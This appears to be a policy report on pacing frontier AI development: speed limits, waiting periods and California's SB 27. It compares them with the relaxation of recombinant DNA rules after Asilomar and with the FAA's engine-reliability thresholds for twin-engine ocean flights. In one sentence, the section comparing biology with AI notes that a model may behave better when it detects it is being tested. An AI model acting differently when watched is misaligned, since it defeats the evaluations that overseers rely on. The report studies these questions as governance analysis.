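In late November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

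Under the most concrete speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using the model for its own AI research. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait has the greatest effect when progress is fastest, and no official has to measure progress. Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to build and work on the next cannot begin until the wait is over. A 60-day wait then makes the cycle 50% longer. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle three times as long as it would be without one.

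Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that work on the next generation would continue during the wait, because researchers could use the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. In the paper's runs of the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

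These numbers come from a forecast, so their exact values deserve little confidence, but they are well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. If delay grew in proportion to the wait, a year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, because the forecast gives less delay per day of waiting for the 60-day rule than for the 14-day one. The AI Futures Project's nine-month lag is closer to the length needed.

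Anthropic adopted the 14-day version for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the period could grow over time. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security. The postponement is more informative about safety milestones because Anthropic gave unfinished safety work as the reason, whereas the 14-day wait ends on schedule whatever the testers have found.

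A better rule might set a minimum wait and extend it until evaluators had finished a specified list of tests. A company might press the evaluators to finish quickly, as Anthropic's staff felt pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, but the evaluators would still have to sign their results.

Mowshowitz gives the November essay a mixed review in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He agrees that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. He objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good choices by developers can make the risks very small. That assumption matters for pacing because a few extra months per generation may be enough if careful engineering can solve the problems, but if the hardest ones require new science, nobody knows how many months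 to ask for.

### OpenAI's framework and the order of its parts

OpenAI published its own governance framework in June. It wanted to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, and have it evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement. Karpf notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, as did Elon Musk.

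The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines what OpenAI's framework would need in order to work. Its main criticism is that OpenAI's list of obligations is really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For instance, a government cannot enforce a duty to pass a severe-risk test until someone has developed an adequate test. These prerequisites are safety milestones, and leaving them unstated makes it hard to know which duties could start now and which would have to wait.

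Recursive self-improvement is hard to measure because companies have not settled what it means. It could mean that AI writes most of a company's code, doubles its researchers' output, or doubles the overall rate of progress, and these could happen years apart. Anthropic revised its own threshold for automated research twice in 2026 to settle such questions. Without a legal definition, an agency would have to make the same choices, probably while a company was disputing the result.

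### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would turn several of these ideas into state law. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Becker said AI's capabilities "are outpacing our ability to control it". The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is among the sponsors.

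*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two main limits, which would begin on 1 April 2027. A very large developer could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for frontier AI research, including training and running AI agents. It would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a frontier model's weights before using that model to automate such research. During the wait, it could still test the model and sell it to customers. Zach Stein-Perlman, whose 2023 question suggested adapting governance plans to partial progress, co-wrote the analysis. He and his co-authors support the bill and disclose that they have advised one of its sponsors.

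The bill defines a very large developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. The spending requirement follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's advice to regulate companies by what they spend.

Becker's bill does not yet specify the percentage for the compute cap, the length of the wait or the share of revenue that a company could lose in fines. A cap of 80% would not affect a developer that already uses 60% of its computing power for research, but a cap of 20% would force it to cut that research by two-thirds. Until legislators set these numbers, supporters and opponents cannot know whether the bill's effects would be trivial or enormous.

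From July 2027 the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could also slow AI progress in other ways or require developers to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would first have to make formal findings and review less burdensome options. As evidence, developers would send the office monthly reports on their models' capabilities and how they divide their computing power, along with staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work.

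This is the graduated part of the bill, and safety progress could affect it through the office's findings. The cap and the wait would be the same for a developer with excellent safeguards as for one with poor ones. The wait could even discourage safety work. If a developer finds a fault on the fiftieth day of a 60-day wait and retrains the model to remove it, the wait starts again because the weights have changed. That rule prevents developers from swapping in a much stronger model on the last day, but legislators could allow small corrections that an independent evaluator had approved.

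### The exemption below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs

Lifland and colleagues worry most that the limits cover only models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. A company could do its automated research with a smaller new model without waiting. They think training methods are probably improving fast enough for such a model to beat the older, larger ones that the company could use after waiting several months.

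The damage the exemption would do depends on how fast training methods improve. Suppose the wait is nine months and the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues used. A new model trained with just under the limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs would then match a nine-month-old model trained with about 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the damage would be modest. For it to match one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>, methods would have to improve tenfold in nine months, or about 22-fold a year.

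There are two reasons to expect more. Amodei believes AI has drastically sped up its own development since the summer, so the historical rate may already be out of date. A company might also train the small model on the outputs of its newest large one, which could pass on some of the large model's ability even without better methods. The bill restricts using those outputs to improve frontier training, but its definition of a frontier model excludes models below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs.

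The same threshold could help companies escape the compute cap. Only spending on models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs counts towards the $1 billion, so a developer might stop being "very large" by moving enough work to smaller models. The developer could also give a start-up its newest model for research, without a wait and without using up its own cap, and then benefit from the results. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it entirely would subject small research models to the wait, but only at the few companies the bill covers.

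### Too little slowdown, too late

Lifland and colleagues hope the bill might gain a year or so, which they give "quite optimistically" as the upper end. They also fear it would start too late. One of their colleagues gives May 2027 as his median forecast for an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers, and their own medians fall later that year. If the May forecast is right, the cap and the wait would begin about a month before the event they are meant to delay, and the Office of Emergency Services would gain its powers two months after it. Even an April start would be very fast for legislation, since the session begins in earnest only in January.

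Independent checks of the monthly reports would start in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Until then, each developer would choose how to measure its own computing operations, and the regulator could not audit the result. A developer with several kinds of chip could run its research on whichever made the reported share smallest. A companion bill, AB 1, would legally require embedded evaluators, which might help close this gap and would partly answer Karpf's objection to voluntary ones.

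In *RTFB* (2026), Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks self-improvement could be less than a year away and that doing nothing is the greater danger. He reports support from some OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, though one at OpenAI had mixed feelings because he worried about capping research as a fraction of total computing power. That worry has some basis, because under a 30% cap, a developer that triples its data centres can triple its research, so the cap would have to fall to 10% to hold research steady.

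## Genetic engineering after 1974: restrictions eased as evidence came in

Most of the 2026 pacing proposals would slow AI with a cap or a waiting time that stays the same however much safety research improves. Biologists in the 1970s adjusted their restrictions in response to such research. They paused a few kinds of experiment, replaced the pause with graded precautions, and relaxed these as they became more confident the work was safe.

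In recombinant DNA research, biologists join DNA from different species. Bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. A researcher cuts plasmids open with an enzyme and mixes them with pieces of DNA from another species, such as a frog. Some plasmids close up again with a piece of frog DNA inside, and the researcher puts them back into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA each time they divide. Bernard Talbot, an official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), explained in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that this doesn't produce a creature that is half frog. The foreign piece usually adds less than a thousandth to the bacterium's own DNA.

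### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a course that Mertz attended, called Berg to object that the bacteria might spread cancer-causing genes among people. Berg postponed the experiment. Over the next two years, new enzymes made joining DNA much easier, and other laboratories began doing it.

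In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They asked researchers only to think carefully before experimenting with other animal DNA. The pause was therefore much narrower than current proposals to halt AI development.

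The moratorium was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The letter did not specify how to measure progress on either, but it proposed an international meeting early the next year, which would at least provide an occasion to decide.

### What the Asilomar meeting agreed

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the meeting from tapes and interviews. Fredrickson became director of NIH later in 1975 and issued its first rules on recombinant DNA research.

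The most useful new idea was biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive if they escaped. Until then, the discussion had mostly concerned physical barriers such as sealed cabinets. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on the idea, and several participants had drafted a design for a safer virus by the next morning.

On the last day the organisers presented a statement they had written overnight. Only four or five people voted against it, but two of them, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, had signed the 1974 letter. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended that most research resume under four levels of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk. It also recommended that researchers continue to defer work with highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, and large-scale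 cultures that could make harmful products. Protection would be greater at first and change as methods improved and scientists learned more about the risks.

Nobody had shown in the intervening seven months that the experiments were safe. In their statement, the participants gave their own ignorance as the reason for caution. They ended the pause because they now expected to have safer bacteria soon. Those bacteria didn't exist yet, and experiments rated moderate or high risk required weakened organisms, so in practice many of them had to wait.

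### The NIH guidelines of 1976

On 23 June 1976, NIH, the main federal funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They set two scales, one for the laboratory and one for the organism.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
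| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | An isolated facility where scientists work through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets |
| EK1 | A standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, called K-12, with plasmids or viruses unlikely to spread |
| EK2 | A version weakened further, with laboratory tests showing that it hardly ever survives elsewhere |
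| EK3 | An EK2 version that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

NIH based its assumptions about an experiment's danger largely on the source of the foreign DNA. DNA from primates ranked as most dangerous, because it might contain viruses that infect people or genes that would work in the human body. DNA from bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature ranked as least dangerous, and experiments using it needed only P1 and EK1 containment if the bacteria were harmless.

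Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, gives rules that can be followed through for a researcher studying a bird gene:

| Material | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Random fragments of all the bird's DNA | P3 and EK2 |
| One fragment, at least 99% pure, with evidence that it contains no harmful genes | P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1 |
| A thoroughly studied clone from the random fragments, with sufficient evidence that it contains no harmful genes | P2 and EK1 |

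The researcher could therefore move to an easier level by producing evidence about one piece of DNA, without anyone changing the rules. The middle row is also a rough answer to Katz and Sandroni's objection that a graded rule needs a single scale. NIH had two scales and no formula for combining them, so it accepted one step on either in exchange for one step on the other.

The same experiment with random fragments of primate DNA required P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3. Researchers could use the second option only once an EK3 organism had been approved. By January 1977 nobody had submitted one, so they could do the work only in the few P4 laboratories.

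NIH kept a list of forbidden experiments above the graded levels. It included work with the more dangerous microbes, genes for the most powerful toxins, and any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment. Singer concedes that a P4 laboratory and a weakened organism might well have contained some of these experiments, but NIH deferred them because the damage could be too great if containment failed.

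The levels were informed guesses. No measurement showed that bird DNA needed P3 when frog DNA, from a cold-blooded animal, needed only P2. The guidelines described the hazards as speculative, set high initial levels for that reason, and called for a review at least once a year.

### The evidence for relaxing the rules

Biologists first made weakened strains of bacteria that needed nutrients rarely found outside a laboratory, or that sunlight and bile would kill. By January 1977 NIH had certified a strain called χ1776 for use with two plasmids, along with one weakened virus. Certification required survival data, a recommendation from NIH's advisory committee and the director's approval. This was a safety milestone in the full sense, and it allowed experiments that required EK2.

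At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the ordinary K-12 strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. This removed much of the reason for treating every K-12 experiment as a possible cause of an epidemic. In January 1978, virologists meeting at Ascot in England concluded that copying viral DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the infectious virus or its DNA, and usually less risky.

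Basic research helped too. Biologists discovered that the genes of higher organisms are interrupted by stretches called introns, which bacteria cannot process. A bacterium carrying a natural animal gene was therefore unlikely to make the animal's protein.

Researchers could use polyoma virus to test more directly the fear that had stopped Mertz's experiment. The virus infects mice and can cause tumours in newborn laboratory animals, but it does not appear to infect people. Researchers could insert its DNA into *E. coli* on a plasmid, give the bacteria to mice and see whether the mice became infected with the virus.

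To interpret such a test, they needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the whole virus. The average infective dose of injected DNA was 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least about a thousand times as much, were not infected. This was reassuring about swallowing loose DNA, but living bacteria might protect the DNA in the gut.

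The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, planned its own polyoma test in February 1976. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, report that the original plan was to give mice bacteria that carried the viral DNA. The results EMBO's committee discussed in February 1980 came from mouse cells grown in the laboratory. None of the recombinant molecules was as infective as polyoma DNA alone, and most were significantly less so. This supports the conclusion reached at Ascot, though tests on cultured cells cannot show what happens in an animal's gut.

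The historian Susan Wright charges that the planners of the American tests chose weakened bacteria for political reasons, according to an article in the online magazine Grist. The article quotes one planner as saying that using known pathogens would be the wrong direction politically "even though scientifically it does make more sense". According to the article, the weakened bacteria still gave some animals tumours.

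Testing weakened bacteria was a fair way to check a rule that required them, but a poor way to find the worst that could happen, which is the purpose of the "limit evals" Karnofsky proposes for AI. A good result with a weakened strain could justify a lower laboratory containment level for that strain, but not for a hardier one.

### How NIH removed the restrictions

NIH issued its first major relaxation of the guidelines on 22 December 1978. It generally lowered the containment required for experiments, exempted the least hazardous classes, and adopted most of the Ascot recommendations on viruses. In 1976, researchers had needed evidence to obtain a lower containment level. According to Cassata and de Chadarevian, the new guidelines suggested that people who wanted special precautions should now have to justify them.

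This relaxation came three months before Israel and colleagues published their baseline and more than a year before EMBO's committee discussed its final results. Officials may have seen early data, since two of the American polyoma researchers helped organise the Ascot workshop. But the formal case in 1978 rested mainly on experts' conclusions from Falmouth and Ascot, and the polyoma papers mostly confirmed a decision already under way.

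The first revision took more than a year and a half. NIH's advisory committee began drafting it in spring 1977, and two rounds of public comment and two public meetings followed. The 1978 guidelines therefore included a procedure for changing them. Anyone could propose an amendment, which NIH would publish at least 30 days before an open committee meeting. The committee would vote, and a named official would decide.

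NIH then published thirteen further notices of changes or revised guidelines in under four years:

- **1979:** April and July
- **1980:** January (twice), April, July and November
- **1981:** March, July and October
- **1982:** March, April and August

Some notices added provisions to the guidelines. One in January 1980 gave private companies a way to comply voluntarily, and another that April recommended precautions for large-scale work. But Talbot describes the combined effect by August 1982 as a large reduction in restrictions. NIH had exempted many more classes of experiment, lowered containment for most of the rest, and stopped requiring prior approval in many cases. Institutions with NIH funding still had to follow the guidelines, and some experiments still needed approval from a local committee or from NIH.

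The graded system was also becoming simpler. In February 1980 EMBO's committee called for a "radical simplification" that would separate the vast majority of experiments, whose risks were insignificant, from the very few that might be hazardous. Having many levels of restriction had been useful while biologists did not know which experiments were dangerous, but a single dividing line seemed sufficient for most purposes once they thought they knew.

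### Whether the system worked

By 1983 researchers had produced millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot reported that no actual hazard had appeared. He concluded that scientists had at first overestimated the risks. On this view, the rules started strict and loosened as knowledge improved, as promised at Asilomar.

A clean safety record cannot show how much the precautions contributed. If the experiments were harmless, strict containment took time and money without preventing any harm. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg, for example, built a high-containment facility that the relaxed rules soon made obsolete. Fredrickson insists that the 1975 decision be judged by what people knew then. That seems right for the original caution, but it doesn't tell us whether NIH loosened the rules at the right speed.

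### Who judged the evidence

The organisers chose the participants, and most of those who assessed the hazards wanted to do the research. During the meeting, members of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, circulated a letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone. They asked for the pause to continue until the public had a larger part in the decision, but the meeting never formally discussed their letter. The group's *Dealing With Experts* argued that estimates of risk and benefit were partly speculative and so depended on the experts' own values.

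NIH later answered some of this criticism. Its advisory committee began with 14 scientists, but from 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Local safety committees had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further in 1976, when its council asked Harvard and MIT to suspend P3 and P4 research for six months while a board of residents studied the matter. The members included a nurse, a community worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few extra restrictions. *Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that the lasting effect was to present the hazards of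 this research as a matter of urban public health rather than national research policy. The episode also weakens the claim that only specialists could have judged the evidence.

### Commercial and international pressure

Stanford filed a patent application on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Cohen, one of the two named inventors, had signed the letter calling for the pause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a later breach of the rules during the race to make human insulin. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach in February and kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them.

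The rules were strict about natural human DNA because it might carry unknown viruses or harmful genes. The company Genentech legally avoided the need for a P4 laboratory by paying chemists to build an artificial insulin gene instead. This also removed much of the hazard that the threshold was meant to address. By contrast, a developer that avoids a compute threshold by training an AI model just below it may leave the model's dangers unchanged.

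Competition between countries, like commerce, created pressure to loosen the rules. By late 1977 French authorities had approved an experiment with viral DNA in a P3 laboratory that American rules would have confined to P4. A European representative described such differences at an NIH hearing that December, and *The New York Times* reported them. Cassata and de Chadarevian also found that EMBO intended its risk experiments both to identify real dangers and to reduce regulation. Wanting to reduce regulation doesn't make the results false, but it is a good reason to have someone else design the experiments.

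### Questions outside the table

At the opening session, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, excluded human genetic engineering and military uses from discussion. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month later, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, but no comparable agreement covered human engineering or who would profit from the technology. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss such questions, but did not.

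These omissions made agreement easier, because participants could assign frog DNA to a containment level without agreeing on whether to alter human embryos. But people could then mistake success on the narrow question for success on the wider ones. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees Asilomar's legacy in its model of scientific self-regulation, not in its particular rules. At the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025, the historian Luis Campos told Michigan Public (2025) that Asilomar had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many different ways.

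### Why it was easier than AI

Biologists could separate the hazard into parts and test them. They could measure how long a strain survived, feed polyoma virus DNA to mice, and repeat the work elsewhere. Being tested did not change how the DNA behaved, whereas Mythos 5.2 may behave better when it detects signs of a test. NIH could also assign a containment level based on an experiment's ingredients before it began, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

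The rules were also easy to enforce where most of the early research took place. They were not law, but federal agencies could enforce them on the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several after a federal committee recommended extending the rules to industry, but none reached the floor of either chamber. By 1983 only 51 companies had voluntarily registered their safety committees with NIH. Private companies develop most frontier AI, so a government that relied on research grants to enforce its rules could not enforce them on most of the field.

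## Twin-engine flights over oceans: permission extended with engine reliability

American airlines need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the routes they fly, whereas NIH could not bind private companies. Since 1985 the FAA has let twin-engine airliners fly farther from the nearest airport as their engines have become more reliable. It measures reliability by how often engines shut down in flight and allows longer distances at lower shutdown rates. Of the cases in this report, this one is the closest to a graduated trigger with a numerical threshold at each step.

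### The 60-minute rule

An airliner with two engines can fly on one. Because the second engine could also fail before the crew can land, regulators limited the distance to the nearest usable airport. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), a guide for airlines, traces this limit to 1936, when operators of airplanes with two piston engines had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along the route. In 1953 regulators set the limit at 60 minutes' flying time on reduced power for airplanes with two or three engines, and in 1964 they exempted three-engine airplanes.

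The caution made sense for piston engines. According to FlightGlobal, shutting down one engine out of four was routine on Atlantic crossings. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and airlines wanted to fly twin-engine jets across the ocean because they were cheaper to run. In 1977, the FAA allowed them to fly up to 75 minutes from an airport in the Caribbean. According to AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever*, TWA flew a Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris with FAA observers aboard in February 1985. That June, the FAA published a general procedure for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport. The scheme became known as ETOPS, which originally stood for extended operations with two engines.

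### The steps and their limits

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which turned two decades of guidance into binding rules, sets out the current limits. One limit applies to all airplanes of a given type worldwide. A looser one applies to each airline's own fleet, and exceeding it triggers an investigation.

| Longest permitted flight to an airport | First allowed | Worldwide limit (shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours) | Level at which an airline must investigate |
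|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05, with repairs planned to bring it to 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 2000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 240 minutes or more, on certain routes | 2007 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The FAA approved the first twin-engine airplanes for extended flights over oceans without a defined standard of engine reliability, according to *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that led to the 2007 rule. Instead, the agency looked at every cause of engine trouble and required a repair for each. Airlines objected to the constant upgrades. In late 1988, the FAA added a target reliability rate to its guidance, which let it stop demanding new repairs as long as the engines met that rate.

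The 207-minute step shows how industry pressure can loosen a graduated limit. The airlines' trade association asked for 15% more than 180 minutes in 1999. The FAA agreed the next year, but only for flights on which weather or airport closures ruled out the normal limit. European regulators later argued that such flights should meet the stricter shutdown-rate limit of 0.01. The FAA refused because it considered them basically 180-minute operations. A commentator in AVweb's *ETOPS Mania* expected 240 minutes to follow as "a matter of course" if nothing went wrong. The FAA did later allow 240 minutes, but by then it required the lower shutdown rate.

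European regulators also proposed a limit for the longest flights that would have fallen gradually from 0.014 to 0.01 as the permitted diversion time rose from three hours to ten. The FAA preferred a single limit of 0.01 for everything beyond three hours, so that it would not have to reassess the engines each time a manufacturer wanted a longer diversion time. It reasoned that below that rate, other dangers matter more than independent engine failures, so the permitted diversion time should depend on things like how long the cargo fire suppression system lasts.

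Behind this reasoning is a simple formula for comparing routes:

risk index = route length × average distance to an airport × (shutdown rate)<sup>2</sup>

The rate is squared because both engines have to fail. Halving the rate from 0.02 to 0.01 divides the index by four, so an airplane could fly four times as far from an airport, on average, at the same calculated risk.

### Conditions besides the shutdown rate

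The FAA first approves a combination of airplane and engine, then approves each airline that wants to fly it. The airplane needs at least three independent sources of electricity. Its cargo fire suppression must last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes.

Airlines must try to avoid doing the same maintenance on both engines during one visit. If they can't, they need extra supervision or separate mechanics, because one person's mistake could otherwise disable both. Mechanics had nearly disabled all three engines of an Eastern Airlines jet by installing the same small part incorrectly on each. Before an ocean flight, the airline must also check the weather at airports where the plane might divert, and load enough fuel to reach one after an engine failure or a loss of cabin pressure.

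The airline also normally needs a year's experience with the airplane to get approval for 120 minutes, and another year at that level to get 180. An accelerated process can take six months (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007), and most later approvals used it, according to the FAA. Inspectors then watch the airline fly the proposed route. On that flight or in a simulator beforehand, the crew must show that it can handle an emergency such as losing an engine and normal electrical power at the same time.

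Losing approval depends much more on judgement. An airline whose 12-month average exceeds its investigation level has 30 days to report its findings. The FAA promises not to revoke approval solely because of a high rate, since a small airline can exceed a limit through bad luck. Ten twins flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours. Even if the true rate were exactly 0.01, the airline would have a 52% chance of at least one shutdown in the year. But if inspectors find a common cause, such as poor maintenance, they can shorten the airline's permitted distance or withdraw approval until it fixes the problem. If the fault lies in the design, they can order repairs or withdraw approval for that type of airplane.

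### How many hours the evidence takes

Suppose a new engine has had no shutdowns. A regulator can be 95% confident that its true shutdown rate is below 0.02 per 1,000 hours once it has run long enough that an engine with a rate of exactly 0.02 would have only a 5% chance of no shutdowns. By the Poisson formula from the 500-scenario test, that chance is e<sup>−λ</sup>, where λ is the expected number of shutdowns. It falls to 5% when λ is about 3, which takes 150,000 engine hours at a rate of 0.02. Ten twins flying ten hours a day would accumulate those hours in about two years, and a hundred would take 75 days. A limit of 0.01 needs twice as many hours.

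The FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours for its assessment. An engine exactly at the 0.02 limit would average five shutdowns in that time. One with a true rate of 0.03 would average 7.5 and would have five or fewer about 24% of the time, the same chance the worse AI model had of passing the 500-scenario test. For 95% confidence, the FAA could have allowed no more than one shutdown. It accepted weaker statistical evidence, but its engineers also investigated the cause of each failure.

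Airplanes accumulate these hours quickly because the worldwide rate includes every flight by the type, and most of those flights may never go near an ocean. An engine shutdown half an hour from an airport is seldom dangerous, but it counts towards the rate as much as one in mid-Atlantic. The FAA could therefore collect evidence for the riskier permission from flights on which failures did little harm.

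Regulators could not have measured the rate of double engine failures directly, because such failures are too rare. On an eight-hour flight with two engines and a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the chance that one engine shuts down is about 1 in 3,100. If the diversion then takes three hours, the chance that the other engine also fails is about 1 in 17,000. Together, these give roughly one double failure in 52 million flights. To confirm with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, regulators would need about 156 million flights without a double failure, which would take more than 400 years at 1,000 flights a day.

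The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, double failures from shared causes alone would occur about once in 3 million flights, some 17 times as often as independent ones. Halving the shutdown rate would halve this risk instead of quartering it. The FAA called shared causes, chain reactions and running out of fuel the biggest threat to long flights. Its examples include a Boeing 747 that flew into volcanic ash over Alaska, which severely damaged all four engines.

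The same arithmetic applies to any new technology. To show with 95% confidence that a severe failure happens less than once in a million uses, regulators need about 3 million uses without one. If even one such failure is unacceptable, they have to infer its probability from smaller failures, and that inference is only as reliable as their understanding of how small failures combine into large ones.

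### The Boeing 777

In 1990 Boeing applied to certify the 777, a new twin-engine airplane, and sought permission for 180-minute flights from the first day of service. Existing guidance would have required years of shorter flights first. FlightGlobal describes the FAA as reluctant at first. In The Seattle Times' *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (1993), Boeing replied to critics by promising more than 70 new tests of the engines and more than 140 of other systems.

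Two of the seven parties that commented on the FAA's plan opposed 180 minutes without some service experience. One of them suggested starting at 120 minutes and moving to 180 after 20,000 engine-hours for an engine based on older technology, or 50,000 for one with new technology. In its FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994), the agency rejected this and accepted five kinds of evidence together:

- **Design:** Boeing had to design the propulsion system to prevent shutdowns, where earlier rules had only required an airplane to survive them.
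- **Past failures:** The new design had to eliminate the known causes of shutdowns and diversions on older airplanes.
- **Tests:** These included 3,000 simulated flights for an engine and 1,000 flights for a complete airplane.
- **Results:** Failures during flight testing had to be no more frequent or serious than those expected of airplanes already approved for 180 minutes.
- **Corrections:** Boeing had to fix every problem relevant to these flights before approval and promptly report any that appeared later.

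The tests could not establish the shutdown rate. If the 1,000 flights averaged three hours, they would produce 6,000 engine-hours. Even with no shutdowns, that would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below 0.5 per 1,000 hours, which is 25 times the limit. The 50,000 hours the critics proposed would also have been too few, since even with no shutdowns they would show only that the rate was below 0.06 per 1,000 hours, three times the limit.

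The FAA relied instead on experience with earlier airplanes, in which 99% of the problems that caused shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 flights. It therefore expected a test of that length to reveal virtually all such problems. This is a good reason to expect a test to find faults that affect every engine, but a weaker reason to expect it to find a fault that affects one engine in fifty, which a single test engine would probably miss and a fleet would reveal. An initial 120-minute limit would have given some protection against such faults with only a modest delay, because ten airplanes flying ten hours a day would have reached 50,000 engine-hours in about eight months.

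When United Airlines received the first 777 in 1995, American and European officials were still studying the test data, according to Norris in FlightGlobal. The tests had included 90 flights simulating United's own operations and a three-hour flight on one engine. The 777 entered service that year with American approval for 180 minutes. In 2000 the FAA chose the same airplane for its 207-minute permission, and in 2007 it added approval at entry into service to its general rules. Approving the 777 that early seems to have turned out well, but Boeing and the engine makers could learn from decades of similar machines.

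### The record since 1985

Airlines worldwide flew fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, engine shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, half the rate the FAA had once thought was the best the industry could achieve. The FAA credits better designs and the aggressive maintenance that manufacturers and airlines adopted to stay below the limits. Engines would probably have improved without the rules, but the rules gave manufacturers a strong commercial reason to fix faults that an airplane could survive.

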